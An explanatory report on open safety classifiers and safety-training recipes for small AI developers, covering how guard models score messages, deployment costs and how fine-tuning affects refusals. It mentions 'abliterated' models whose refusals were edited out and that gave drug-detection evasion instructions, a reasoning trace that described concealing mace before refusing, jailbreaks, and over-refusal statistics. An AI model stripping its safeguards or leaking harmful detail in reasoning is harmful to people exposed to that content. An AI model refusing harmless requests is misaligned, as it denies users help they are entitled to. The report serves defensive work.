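# Do small AI developers use open safety classifiers and safety-training recipes, and does it make their systems safer?

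## What are open safety tools, and which developers are they meant for?

Open safety tools are free models, datasets and methods that companies and research groups publish so that other developers can keep AI systems from producing harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Most are either safety classifiers or safety-training recipes. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a separate model that labels a user's message or a system's answer as acceptable or harmful. A safety-training recipe is a published dataset and method for training a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

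Large AI companies have staff who build such protections. The open releases matter more to smaller developers, such as startups, hobbyists and university groups, that have little or no safety staff and build on models they did not train from scratch. Many of these teams use open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify under the terms of a licence.

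### Where a developer can stop harmful output

Developers can stop a harmful answer by training the model not to give it, by checking the incoming message, or by checking the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company uses all three in its own products, an approach it calls defence in depth.

Safety training changes the model itself, so every copy of the weights includes the protection and needs no extra software. The usual side effect is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests, such as explaining how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

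Safety classifiers perform the two checks. An input check looks for messages that break the developer's rules, and often for jailbreaks, which are messages written to get round the model's training. An output check examines what the model has produced. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first open classifier, illustrates the difference with an exchange in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the system suggests stealing one from the zoo. An input check alone would miss the suggested crime because the user's question is innocent.

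Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of 18 guard models, describes a model that was asked about hiding mace from airport security. The model refused in its final answer, but its reasoning had already described ways to conceal the spray. An application that displays the reasoning therefore has to check it as well as the answer.

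A classifier only labels text, and the developer decides what the system does next. A stock refusal can be the wrong response. For example, the guidelines for the first Llama Guard treat any reply to a person who expresses an intent to self-harm as inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if the reply is supportive, so a bare "I can't help with that" would violate them.

### Four kinds of smaller developer

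How much a team has to add depends mostly on how it gets its model.

Some developers build on a closed model, which they reach through an API, a connection that sends text to the provider's servers and returns an answer. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the report of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, that most closed models served this way include some built-in protection, such as filters on inputs and outputs. A startup that uses one begins with a model trained to refuse some requests, and probably with some filtering too. It still has to add rules for its own product, because a general filter may well allow diet advice that a homework helper for ten-year-olds should not give.

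A developer who hosts an open-weight model gets whatever refusals the original maker trained into it, but not the filters the maker runs around its own products, so checking inputs and outputs becomes the developer's job. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), the post that introduced Llama Guard, Meta recommended that developers check and filter every input and output according to rules suited to the application. Open classifiers fit this group best. These developers don't always have to run the classifier themselves. The cloud company OVHcloud, for example, hosts guard models, and its *Safety first* explains how to use them.

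Some developers fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further on new data, and republish the results, which are also called fine-tunes. These developers publish weights and may never run a service, in which case they have no messages to check. They can include a safety-training recipe in their own training, test the outcome, and recommend a classifier in the model card, the document published with a model that describes its training, uses and tests. People who download the model can ignore the recommendation. Some republishers want to undo safety training. Wu and colleagues used "abliterated" models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Abliteration is an edit that suppresses a model's refusals and leaves most of its abilities intact. On a request about evading drug detection, the original model refused in its final answer, while the abliterated copy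 gave explicit instructions.

Academic deployers, such as a university group that puts a chatbot in front of students or patients, may use a closed model or host an open one, and they inherit the protections of whichever they choose. Their difficulty lies more in the setting. François and colleagues point out that the harms people will accept in education differ drastically from those they will accept in healthcare, so a general-purpose list of forbidden topics may suit neither. The group needs its own policy, the written list of what a classifier should flag. (A fixed list of categories is a taxonomy.)

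### Releases from 2023 to 2026

Before Llama Guard, small teams could send messages to a moderation API, a hosted service that classifies messages without the developer running a model. Google (through its Perspective API), OpenAI and Microsoft (through Azure) each offered one. Inan and colleagues found these services a poor fit for chatbots because none treated the user's message and the system's answer as separate problems, each enforced a fixed policy, developers could not fine-tune them, and they ran on small models.

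Meta announced Llama Guard on 7 December 2023, with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. In 2024 Google released ShieldGemma, an English-only classifier in three sizes that covers sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. The Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard the same year, also for English, with misinformation and privacy among its categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3, also released in 2024, extended the original to eight languages.

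Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, released Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025 for English, Chinese and other languages. On 29 October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the developer writes. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reported on a family of free classifiers for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The classifiers' categories include malicious instructions and dangerous operations. On 4 August, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presented a classifier for text and images that takes its policy as a plain-language yes-or-no question. On 6 October, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced PolicyLM-1.7B, a small model that applies a developer's policy fast enough for live chat.

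The biggest change over these three years is that developers now supply the policy from the start when they use gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral or PolicyLM. The first Llama Guard came with a sample taxonomy that Meta had trained it on, although developers could already swap in new categories. Writing the policy suits a team with unusual needs, but it is extra work for a team that has never written one.

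### From release to benefit

A free classifier, like a smoke alarm, helps users only if several steps after its release succeed, and each can fail by itself.

| Step | What it means for a safety classifier | A smoke alarm that fails at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Anyone can obtain the model | The fire service promises free alarms, but none reach the shops |
| Tried | A developer downloads the model and runs it on some messages | The alarms reach the shops and nobody takes one home |
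| Deployed | The model checks messages in a live product | A family presses the test button once and puts the alarm in a drawer |
| Configured well | The policy and settings suit the product | The alarm hangs above the toaster and goes off every morning until someone removes the battery |
| Harm reduced | Fewer people come to harm through the product | The alarm works in the hallway, but the fire starts in a detached garage |
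| Reduced by more than would have happened anyway | The same developers would otherwise have had weaker protection | The alarm wakes the family, but so does the one the landlord had already fitted |

Developers need to configure a classifier as well as switch it on. Many classifiers give each message a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a message is flagged. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of harmful messages that are flagged. It also tends to raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that are flagged. A forum for cancer patients and a cybersecurity firm will want different settings, and probably different policies. Ponak and colleagues recall an old example of poor configuration. In 1996, residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet service AOL because its profanity filter, working as designed, matched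 four letters inside the town's name.

Help Net Security calls Llama Guard 3 the most widely downloaded content-safety model. Downloads are only loose evidence for the second row of the table, since a developer may download a model without testing it, and popularity is a bad guide to how much a tool catches. When Wu and colleagues scored guard models on user prompts, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 reached 73 out of 100 on F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged messages that really are harmful). Eleven of the other 17 models did better. The comparison is not quite fair to Llama Guard, because the benchmark has its own risk categories and, as Inan and colleagues warn, a classifier built around one taxonomy is hard to judge by another.

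The last row of the table, the additional effect, is the hardest to establish. It is the safety gained over what the same developers would have had if the open tool had not been released. A startup using a closed API may already have the provider's filters, and one that hosts its own model could have paid for a moderation API. If an open classifier replaces one of these, the additional effect may be small even if the classifier works well. The effect should be larger for a team that would otherwise have run an open-weight model with no checks.

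### The case for the tools, and the doubt

The optimistic view is that free tools let small teams use safety work they could never afford to do themselves. Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field". For the first Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team, specialists who probe AI systems for failures, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports that Shieldstral was trained on about 54.1 million examples. A three-person startup will not assemble that much data, but according to Mistral AI it can run the finished classifier on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that outsiders can also study and adapt an open model, and that nobody can later withdraw it. ROOST is a non-profit that distributes free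 safety software, and it helped prepare gpt-oss-safeguard for release.

Downloading a safety tool may give a developer only part of what makes a large company's protections work. OpenAI says that in some recent launches it has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning, the method behind gpt-oss-safeguard. It gave that model away, but whoever runs it pays for the computing. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the model, which favours organisations able to collect such examples. Using the model also takes labour. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, covers how to write a policy, how long to make it and how to feed the results into a working moderation system. These are tasks for safety staff, and smaller developers have few or none.

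François and colleagues add that classifiers slow a system down, use memory, flag some harmless content, miss some harmful content and need upkeep, and that developers often struggle to find one that fits. Ponak and colleagues, who promote these tools, also say the right choice is not always obvious, and published a guide to choosing among open safety models for that reason.

Early releases seem to have left some demand unmet. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and non-profits, about the state of open-source safety in 2024. Respondents rated safety at about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications. Better guardrails came third among their requests, after better safety evaluations and automated red-teaming, even though Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were already free to download. But about half of the 110 responses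 came from enterprises, so the survey is weak evidence about startups. It also doesn't show whether respondents who wanted better guardrails had tried the existing ones.

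## How does an open safety classifier work, and what does it take to run one?

Most open safety classifiers are language models that a company or research group has fine-tuned to label text. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer's software puts the safety question in a prompt that the model should complete with a label. Classifiers differ mostly in the prompt's wording and in who writes the rules it contains.

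### A message's path through Llama Guard

To check an answer that suggests stealing a tiger from the zoo, the developer's software puts the whole exchange into a template, which Inan and colleagues divide into four parts. The first part gives the task, which is to check the agent's messages for unsafe content. The second is a numbered list of categories, each with a note on what the agent should not do and what it can do. The third is the conversation, with every line marked as the user's or the agent's. The fourth sets the output format. The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must list the violated categories.

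Llama Guard then continues the text. For the tiger answer, it outputs "unsafe" and, on the next line, "O3", the code for criminal planning. To check the user's question, the software changes the wording of the task to refer to the user's messages instead of the agent's, and the output is "safe". The same model can do both checks because Inan and colleagues trained it on both wordings.

Llama Guard also computes a score behind its label. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability of "unsafe" in first position works as a score between 0 and 1. Messages that score 0.55 and 0.99 can both get the label "unsafe". The sample code in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the third version, returns only the written label, so developers who copy it have to add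 code to see the score.

Developers can edit the category list by deleting a category, or by adding one with a description and perhaps two to four examples. This works because, during training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category from the template and changed the correct answer to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the listed categories. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them. If the list has only one category, the score refers to that category alone.

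Llama Guard 3 works the same way with 14 categories, coded S1 to S14, including specialised advice, privacy, elections and the abuse of code interpreters, which are tools that let a model run programs. Meta warns that classifying content about defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems for products where those categories matter a lot.

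### Yes-or-no classifiers and their scores

ShieldGemma judges a message against one policy at a time. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a prompt that contains the user's message, a principle such as "No Hate Speech" with its definition, and the question of whether the message violates it. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". A developer who cares about four kinds of harm can ask four questions, get four scores, and be stricter about some harms than others. For an overall verdict, Google's researchers take the highest score.

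Asking more questions also creates more chances for a mistake. If each of four questions wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the mistakes fall on different messages, the product wrongly flags 4%.

Shieldstral also answers yes or no, but to the developer's own question. *Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral AI's technical report, gives the formula for its score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

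Here z_yes and z_no are logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The formula uses only the logits for "yes" and "no".

Suppose a message produces z_yes = 2.0 and z_no = 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so s = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The product flags the message at a threshold of 0.5, Shieldstral's default, but lets it through at 0.9. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 1.5 here. A gap of zero gives a score of 0.5, and a score of 0.9 takes a gap of about 2.2.

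ShieldGemma's formula has two extra settings: a temperature T, which divides both values before the exponentials, and a constant α, which moves every score towards one half. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google's researchers used in their tests, the formula gives the same result as Shieldstral's. With T = 2 and α = 0, the score in the example falls from 0.82 to 0.68. A developer who copies a threshold of 0.7 from another team would therefore flag the message at T = 1 but miss it at T = 2.

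Mistral AI describes Shieldstral's scores as calibrated. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the messages that score 0.8 break the policy. A developer can't assume the scores will stay calibrated for a new question or an unusual group of users, and has to test them on the product's own messages.

### Policies that the developer writes

A classifier that accepts any question must be trained to base its answer on that question. Otherwise, it could learn to answer "yes" to any nasty text, whatever the developer asked. Mistral AI addressed this by pairing the same text with different questions. For example, one training text urges someone to wait until people are asleep and then burn the place down. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. To make about 4.4 million such examples, the company used a language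 model to rewrite harmless sentences into harmful ones across 73 detailed categories.

A narrow question therefore covers only a narrow range of content. The company's evaluation set labels a text about kidnapping "no" when the question is whether the text describes deliberate physical harm, so a developer who asks Shieldstral only about violence can expect some kidnapping plans to pass. A broad question such as "Is this content harmful?" covers more, but the meaning of "harmful" then depends on what the model learned from its training data. Developers can also ask for strict or lenient judgment in the instruction before the question.

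gpt-oss-safeguard takes a full written policy. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety systems to new policies, includes one that sorts each topic into violating and allowed content. Under specialised advice, recommending a medical action without stating uncertainty or suggesting a professional is a violation, while general educational information is allowed. The name of a category could not convey that distinction.

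The model writes out its reasoning about the policy before it gives a verdict. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper, a small piece of software that handles the formatting. The wrapper puts the policy in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, and adds a request to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Groq, a company that hosts the model, has a page titled *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* with a sample that requests a verdict, a category and a short rationale.

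A written rationale helps a developer find the sentence in the policy that caused a wrong decision. Producing it takes time and computing power, so developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). The model usually outputs a verdict rather than a score, so a developer who finds it too strict will mostly edit the policy instead of moving a threshold. It works only on text, so an app that handles images needs another tool to check them.

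### Refusals and checks during generation

A classifier that checks only for harm doesn't distinguish a helpful answer from a needless refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a running Python program. The system might explain how, or it might say that it can't give instructions for acts of violence. Both answers are harmless, so the classifier labels both "safe".

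WildGuard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the system refused. A developer can use the first and third judgments to measure over-refusal directly, by counting refusals of harmless requests. WildGuard's training data covers 13 kinds of harm.

Qwen3Guard has a third safety label, "controversial", for content that some products would allow and others would not. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen trained a stricter and a more permissive model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then labeled a text controversial when the two models disagreed. A developer can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). One version of Qwen3Guard also detects refusals.

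Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a classifier needs the finished answer, the developer must either delay showing the answer or check it after the user has read it. Qwen's streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as it appears, so the developer's software can stop an answer mid-sentence. It adds two small classification layers to a Qwen3 model, one for the user's message and one for the answer.

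To train this version, Qwen had to find where each harmful answer became harmful. The team cut the answers off after each token and used several models to write continuations. It marked a token as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a larger model also classified the text up to that token as unsafe. Without this second check, a harmless opening could be marked unsafe because of what other models wrote after it.

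Checking every token takes many classifier calls, and a half-finished sentence is hard to judge. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking sentence by sentence instead. The classifier checks each sentence while the main model writes the next one, and the user sees only the sentences that have passed.

### Small encoder models

Llama Guard and most of its successors generate their labels as text. An encoder instead processes the whole input at once and produces a score for each possible label without generating text, which suits classification and allows much smaller models. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with classifiers of 7 to 27 billion.

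GLiGuard takes as input a list of tasks and their labels, followed by the text to check. In a single pass, it can label the text safe or unsafe, detect a refusal, and identify any of 14 kinds of harm and any of 11 jailbreak strategies. For harms and jailbreak strategies, it assigns every label with a probability of at least 0.5, so one message can receive several.

Fixed rules then combine the results. If the model detects any harm or jailbreak strategy in a user's message, the verdict becomes "unsafe" even if the main label was "safe". If it detects a refusal in an answer, the verdict becomes "safe". Developers can leave rules out, and Zaratiana and colleagues got their best average results using only the main label and the harm categories.

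The refusal rule is a policy hidden in a technical setting. The first Llama Guard's guidelines forbid answering a suicidal user with only a refusal, but the rule would mark that answer as safe. A mental-health service that adopted the rule without noticing this would never see the problem in its own reports.

Developers can choose which of GLiGuard's tasks to run, but the paper doesn't describe writing new policies from scratch. A team with unusual rules has more freedom with Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which presents a related family of encoders that also detect personal information, suggests using both kinds of model, with the encoder checking everything and passing difficult cases to a larger model. A developer might, for instance, allow messages that score below 0.2, block those above 0.9 and send the rest to the larger model.

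### The work left to the developer

Imagine a three-person startup whose chatbot explains leases to tenants. It runs an open-weight model and has chosen Llama Guard 3.

The team first decides whether to check inputs, outputs or both, and how much of the earlier conversation to include. "How do I do that without him noticing?" could refer to a birthday present or a break-in, and the classifier can only distinguish the two using the earlier messages.

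The team also needs somewhere to run the classifier. It can download Llama Guard 3 and run it with standard software, or pay a company that hosts it. At two bytes per parameter, the normal version's 8 billion parameters fill about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, and processing text takes more. Meta's compressed 8-bit version is about 40% smaller and performed almost as well in the company's tests. Shieldstral's 3 billion parameters need about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has 21 billion parameters, but TechInformed reports, citing the model card, that it fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

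The template has to match the classifier. According to *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, the model will not work correctly outside harmony, the message format OpenAI trained it on. Classifiers also differ in how they word their answers. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that take a written policy, includes a prompt for a model called DynaGuard, which answers "PASS" or "FAIL". If the startup's software blocks an answer when the classifier's output contains "unsafe", and the team switches to DynaGuard without changing the software, it will block nothing and show no error. An easy mistake with Llama Guard is to have the software approve any reply containing "safe", since that includes "unsafe".

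The startup still has to do this work if it uses a hosted service. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* has sample code that sends ordinary chat messages and gives no example of moderation. The default temperature on that page is 0.6, which makes the model choose its words partly at random. If the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" were 2.0 and 0.5, as in the earlier example, the model would write "safe" about 8% of the time. The startup should set the temperature to zero so that the same message always gets the same label. It should also check whether the service returns token probabilities, because without them it has no score to set a threshold on.

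Next, the team has to match the classifier's categories to its own rules. Category S6 of Llama Guard 3 covers answers that contain specialised financial, medical or legal advice. This chatbot is meant to explain leases, so the standard settings could flag many of its best answers. The team could delete S6 from the template, or keep it and have the software ignore flags that list only S6. But the probability of "unsafe" reflects all the categories in the template, so an answer full of legal advice may still score high if S6 stays in. A team that relies on a threshold for this score should therefore delete S6.

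When no ready-made category fits, a developer can train a custom classifier. Google's guidance for developers describes a tutorial that fine-tunes a small model to detect hate speech. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.80 with 200 labelled examples and about 0.84 with 800. A few hundred examples is a realistic target for a small team, although a single tutorial on hate speech is limited evidence for other subjects.

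To choose a threshold, the startup needs messages from its own users, or realistic imitations if it has not launched, each labeled by a person. It can then calculate recall and the false-positive rate at several thresholds. Google recommends examining the mistakes as well as the totals. It warns that classifiers can over-flag text that mentions groups that are often targeted, because words such as "Muslim" and "gay" appear often in abusive training examples. The test messages should therefore include cases like a tenant who writes that a landlord turned him away for being gay, since the chatbot should help him.

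The startup must also choose what users see when the classifier flags a message. According to Google, most popular chatbots show a stock reply. That would suit a request to forge a signature, but not a tenant facing eviction who mentions suicide. The startup also needs a rule for when the classifier is offline, because letting messages through leaves users unprotected and blocking them all shuts the chatbot down.

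The team needs to retest all of this when it changes the policy, the template, the classifier or the main model. Even an upgrade within one classifier family can cause failures. The first Llama Guard labelled criminal planning O3, but Llama Guard 3 has no O codes and divides crimes among several S categories, so software that still looks for O3 would miss them all. If the startup keeps its labelled messages, it can rerun them after each change and compare the results.

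### What a month of checks costs

Cloudflare lists Llama Guard 3 at $0.484 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million output tokens. If the startup makes 200,000 checks a month at an average of 500 input tokens each, it would pay $48.40 a month for 100 million input tokens. If the classifier writes about five tokens per check, the output adds 3 cents.

The 500 tokens are an assumption, and they have to cover everything the startup pays to send, including any earlier conversation. Checking both the question and the answer counts as two checks, so 200,000 checks are enough for 100,000 exchanges.

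| Monthly use | Input tokens | Cost at Cloudflare's price, before output |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 checks of 500 tokens | 100 million | $48.40 |
| 200,000 checks of 4,000 tokens, with long conversations included | 800 million | $387.20 |
| 2 million checks of 500 tokens | 1 billion | $484.00 |

A developer who rents a graphics processor pays by the hour, whether or not anyone is using the chatbot. A month has about 730 hours, so running the processor all month would cost less than $48.40 only if the hourly price were below 7 cents. At an assumed price of 50 cents an hour, it would cost $365 a month, as much as about 1.5 million hosted checks of 500 tokens.

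The startup's 200,000 checks a month come to fewer than five a minute, so the processor would be idle most of the time. The compact model in *GLiNER Guard* handled 193.6 requests a second on a single A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, it would finish the startup's monthly checks in about 17 minutes. Llama Guard 3 is far larger and would take longer.

Running the classifier in-house makes more sense for a team that has much more traffic, can't send users' messages to another company, or already has a processor with memory to spare. For the startup, staff time will probably cost more than the checks. If labelling a message takes 20 seconds, 500 test messages take nearly three hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, that work alone costs about $110, more than two months of hosted checks.

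## How do published safety-training recipes work, and do they transfer to another developer's model?

Developers pay for safety training once, when they train the model, but they pay to run a safety classifier on every message it checks. They can apply a published recipe to a base model, which predicts text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions, or use it alongside their own data when they fine-tune a chat model for a new task.

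### Supervised training and preference training

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt x and the answer a that the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(a | x)

where p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 to a polite refusal when someone asks for burglary instructions. That example adds −ln 0.1, or 2.30, to the total. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the example adds only 0.69. (Real answers run to many tokens and have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation is the same.)

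Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model on the pairs so that it can score answers, and then use reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For each pair, it reduces

L = −log σ(β(d_better − d_worse))

Here d is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before this stage of training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the constant β. At the start both values of d are zero, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the better answer's probability and halves the worse one's, the values become 0.69 and −0.69, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

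With preference pairs, developers can rank one reply above another even when both are harmless, which they can't do with single answers. For a user who mentions suicide, they can mark a reply with a helpline number as better than a bare refusal.

### What a row of each dataset contains

Each row of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has two versions of a conversation with different final replies, one marked as preferred. The preferred reply can still be a poor one to imitate. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) quotes an exchange from the dataset about whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, in which the assistant replies that it couldn't say because it isn't familiar with stealing from such stores.

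Anthropic meant its HH-RLHF dataset for training reward models and warns developers not to train chat models directly on it. Some have done so anyway. Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7B-chat, whose training mix included HH-RLHF, and found that it refused many harmful requests but often claimed not to understand the question. Similar replies are common in the dataset.

BeaverTails pairs each question with one answer, labels the answer safe or unsafe, and lists the kinds of any harm it contains. Many answers are harmful, so a developer has to filter them out or replace them before supervised training. The related PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has two answers per question and labels separately which is more helpful and which is safer, so it suits preference training.

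WildJailbreak is a dataset that pairs prompts with answers for a model to imitate. Some prompts are plain requests and others are written like jailbreaks, and each group includes both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks are meant to prevent over-refusal, since a model trained only on refusals could learn to reject any prompt with an odd format.

Models that write out their reasoning need training examples that include reasoning as well as answers. A model trained only on final answers may write the instructions in its reasoning and then refuse, as in the earlier airport-security example. STAR-1 (2025), a set of 1,000 examples for reasoning models, therefore includes reasoning about a safety policy before each answer.

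### How many examples a model needs

Bianchi and colleagues ran the best-known test of a small safety-training recipe. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke an AI system, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, most of them refusals. They then fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset plus between 100 and 2,000 of the safety examples. Two graphics processors were enough for the training.

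When trained with no safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000.

Over-refusal grew as Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to the training data. They tested the model on 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" After training with 2,000 safety examples, it responded to more than half of the test prompts as if they were dangerous. The researchers suspect that their training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. WildJailbreak later included many of them.

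In these tests, a few hundred examples protected against direct requests, but the researchers expected experts to find jailbreaks that worked. LLaMA also had no safety training to begin with, whereas a startup today is more likely to fine-tune a chat model that already refuses harmful requests.

A later experiment suggests that models need more safety examples to do well on a tougher test. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained base versions of Llama 2 on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a varying number of safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful prompt from BeaverTails with the response of Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. A classifier then judged the models' answers to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

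| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers, 7B model | Harmful answers, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 71.0% |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| 5,000, chosen at random | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| All, about 7,700 | 3.3% | 9.0% |

Only the safety data varies within each column, so this is fairly clean evidence that the data causes the refusals. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two teams used different prompts and judges. But a developer who stops at a few hundred examples because of the 2023 paper may end up with a model that still answers many harmful requests. The 7B model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, fell from 6.93 with no safety data to 6.68 with all of it, while the 13B model's score rose slightly.

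### The open recipes from Ai2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released WildGuard, also publishes complete recipes for turning a base model into a chat model. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes one for Meta's Llama 3.1. About 12% of its supervised prompts (110,983 of 939,344) concern safety or other requests that a model should decline. They come from WildJailbreak, WildGuard's training data, and CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Ai2 also removed training examples that overlapped with its safety tests, so that the model could not score well by memorising the tests.

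The 8-billion-parameter version scored an average of 93.1 out of 100 on six safety tests after supervised training. That score fell to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, while the model's average over all tests rose from 60.6 to 65.1. The 70-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern. The effect of preference training on safety therefore depends on which responses are labeled as better in the training data, and most of Ai2's prompts for this stage had nothing to do with safety. Another developer who copies these stages but measures safety only after supervised training will overestimate the final model's safety.

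Even so, the finished 8B model scored about 10 points above Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1. Hermes 3, another team's chat model, started from the same 70B base model as Tülu 3 and scored 57.9, compared with 88.3 for Tülu 3. But the recipes differ in nearly everything, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the safety data.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, better isolates the effect of the safety data. Its researchers removed the refusals from an earlier Tülu mix, then fine-tuned a 7B model on it with different safety datasets added. WildJailbreak gave the best safety results. On the dataset's own test, 1.7% of harmful jailbreaks succeeded, and the model refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. This test is easy because its prompts resemble the training data. On a separate set of jailbreaks, the model refused 86.8%.

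*Olmo 3* (2025) applies the same sequence of supervised, preference and reinforcement training to models that Ai2 built from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models trained on it, reused the recipe without the reinforcement learning. It reports 2.1 million supervised examples, 10,957 of them from CoCoNot, and 150,000 preference pairs. Small teams can download all of this, but they are more likely to add the safety portion to their own data than to train on two million examples.

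### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Most smaller developers who fine-tune a model want it to perform better on a task, such as answering questions about leases. Their examples all have helpful answers, and the supervised loss is computed only on those examples. A change to the weights that makes lease answers more likely lowers the loss even if it also makes refusals less likely, because no example calls for a refusal.

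Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning changed models' responses to 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama 2 7B received a 5 on 0.3% of the instructions. After one pass through Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, with Meta's recommended settings, it received a 5 on 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Two other harmless datasets had similar effects.

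The researchers offer two explanations. The model may forget earlier training as new training overwrites it (catastrophic forgetting). Or training for helpfulness may work directly against refusal, since a model that learns to carry out every instruction it sees is less likely to make an exception. Larger learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse.

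In a larger study, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found a less alarming average. They fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary conversations, using methods that train a small number of added parameters and leave the original weights unchanged. Across 235 of the resulting versions, safety scores fell by an average of 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

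The average combines very different outcomes. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the model, and IA3, which learns to scale some of the model's internal signals, mostly preserved safety. P-Tuning, which learns a string of numbers to place before the user's text, produced the most erratic results and some of the largest losses in safety. Google's Gemma 7B was the only model with a significant average decline, while Qwen's model improved slightly. Mistral 7B varied most, but Mistral AI had released it without safety-specific training, and it started at 55 points, compared with 94 for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

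This is fairly good news for small teams, because most of them also use LoRA. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of 49,982 such fine-tunes from Hugging Face and found that about 96% used LoRA. But the choice of data may also explain the gentler result. One of the study's two conversation datasets came from ChatGPT, and Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ChatGPT's conversations can pick up some of its refusals. A company's own task data may not contain any refusals.

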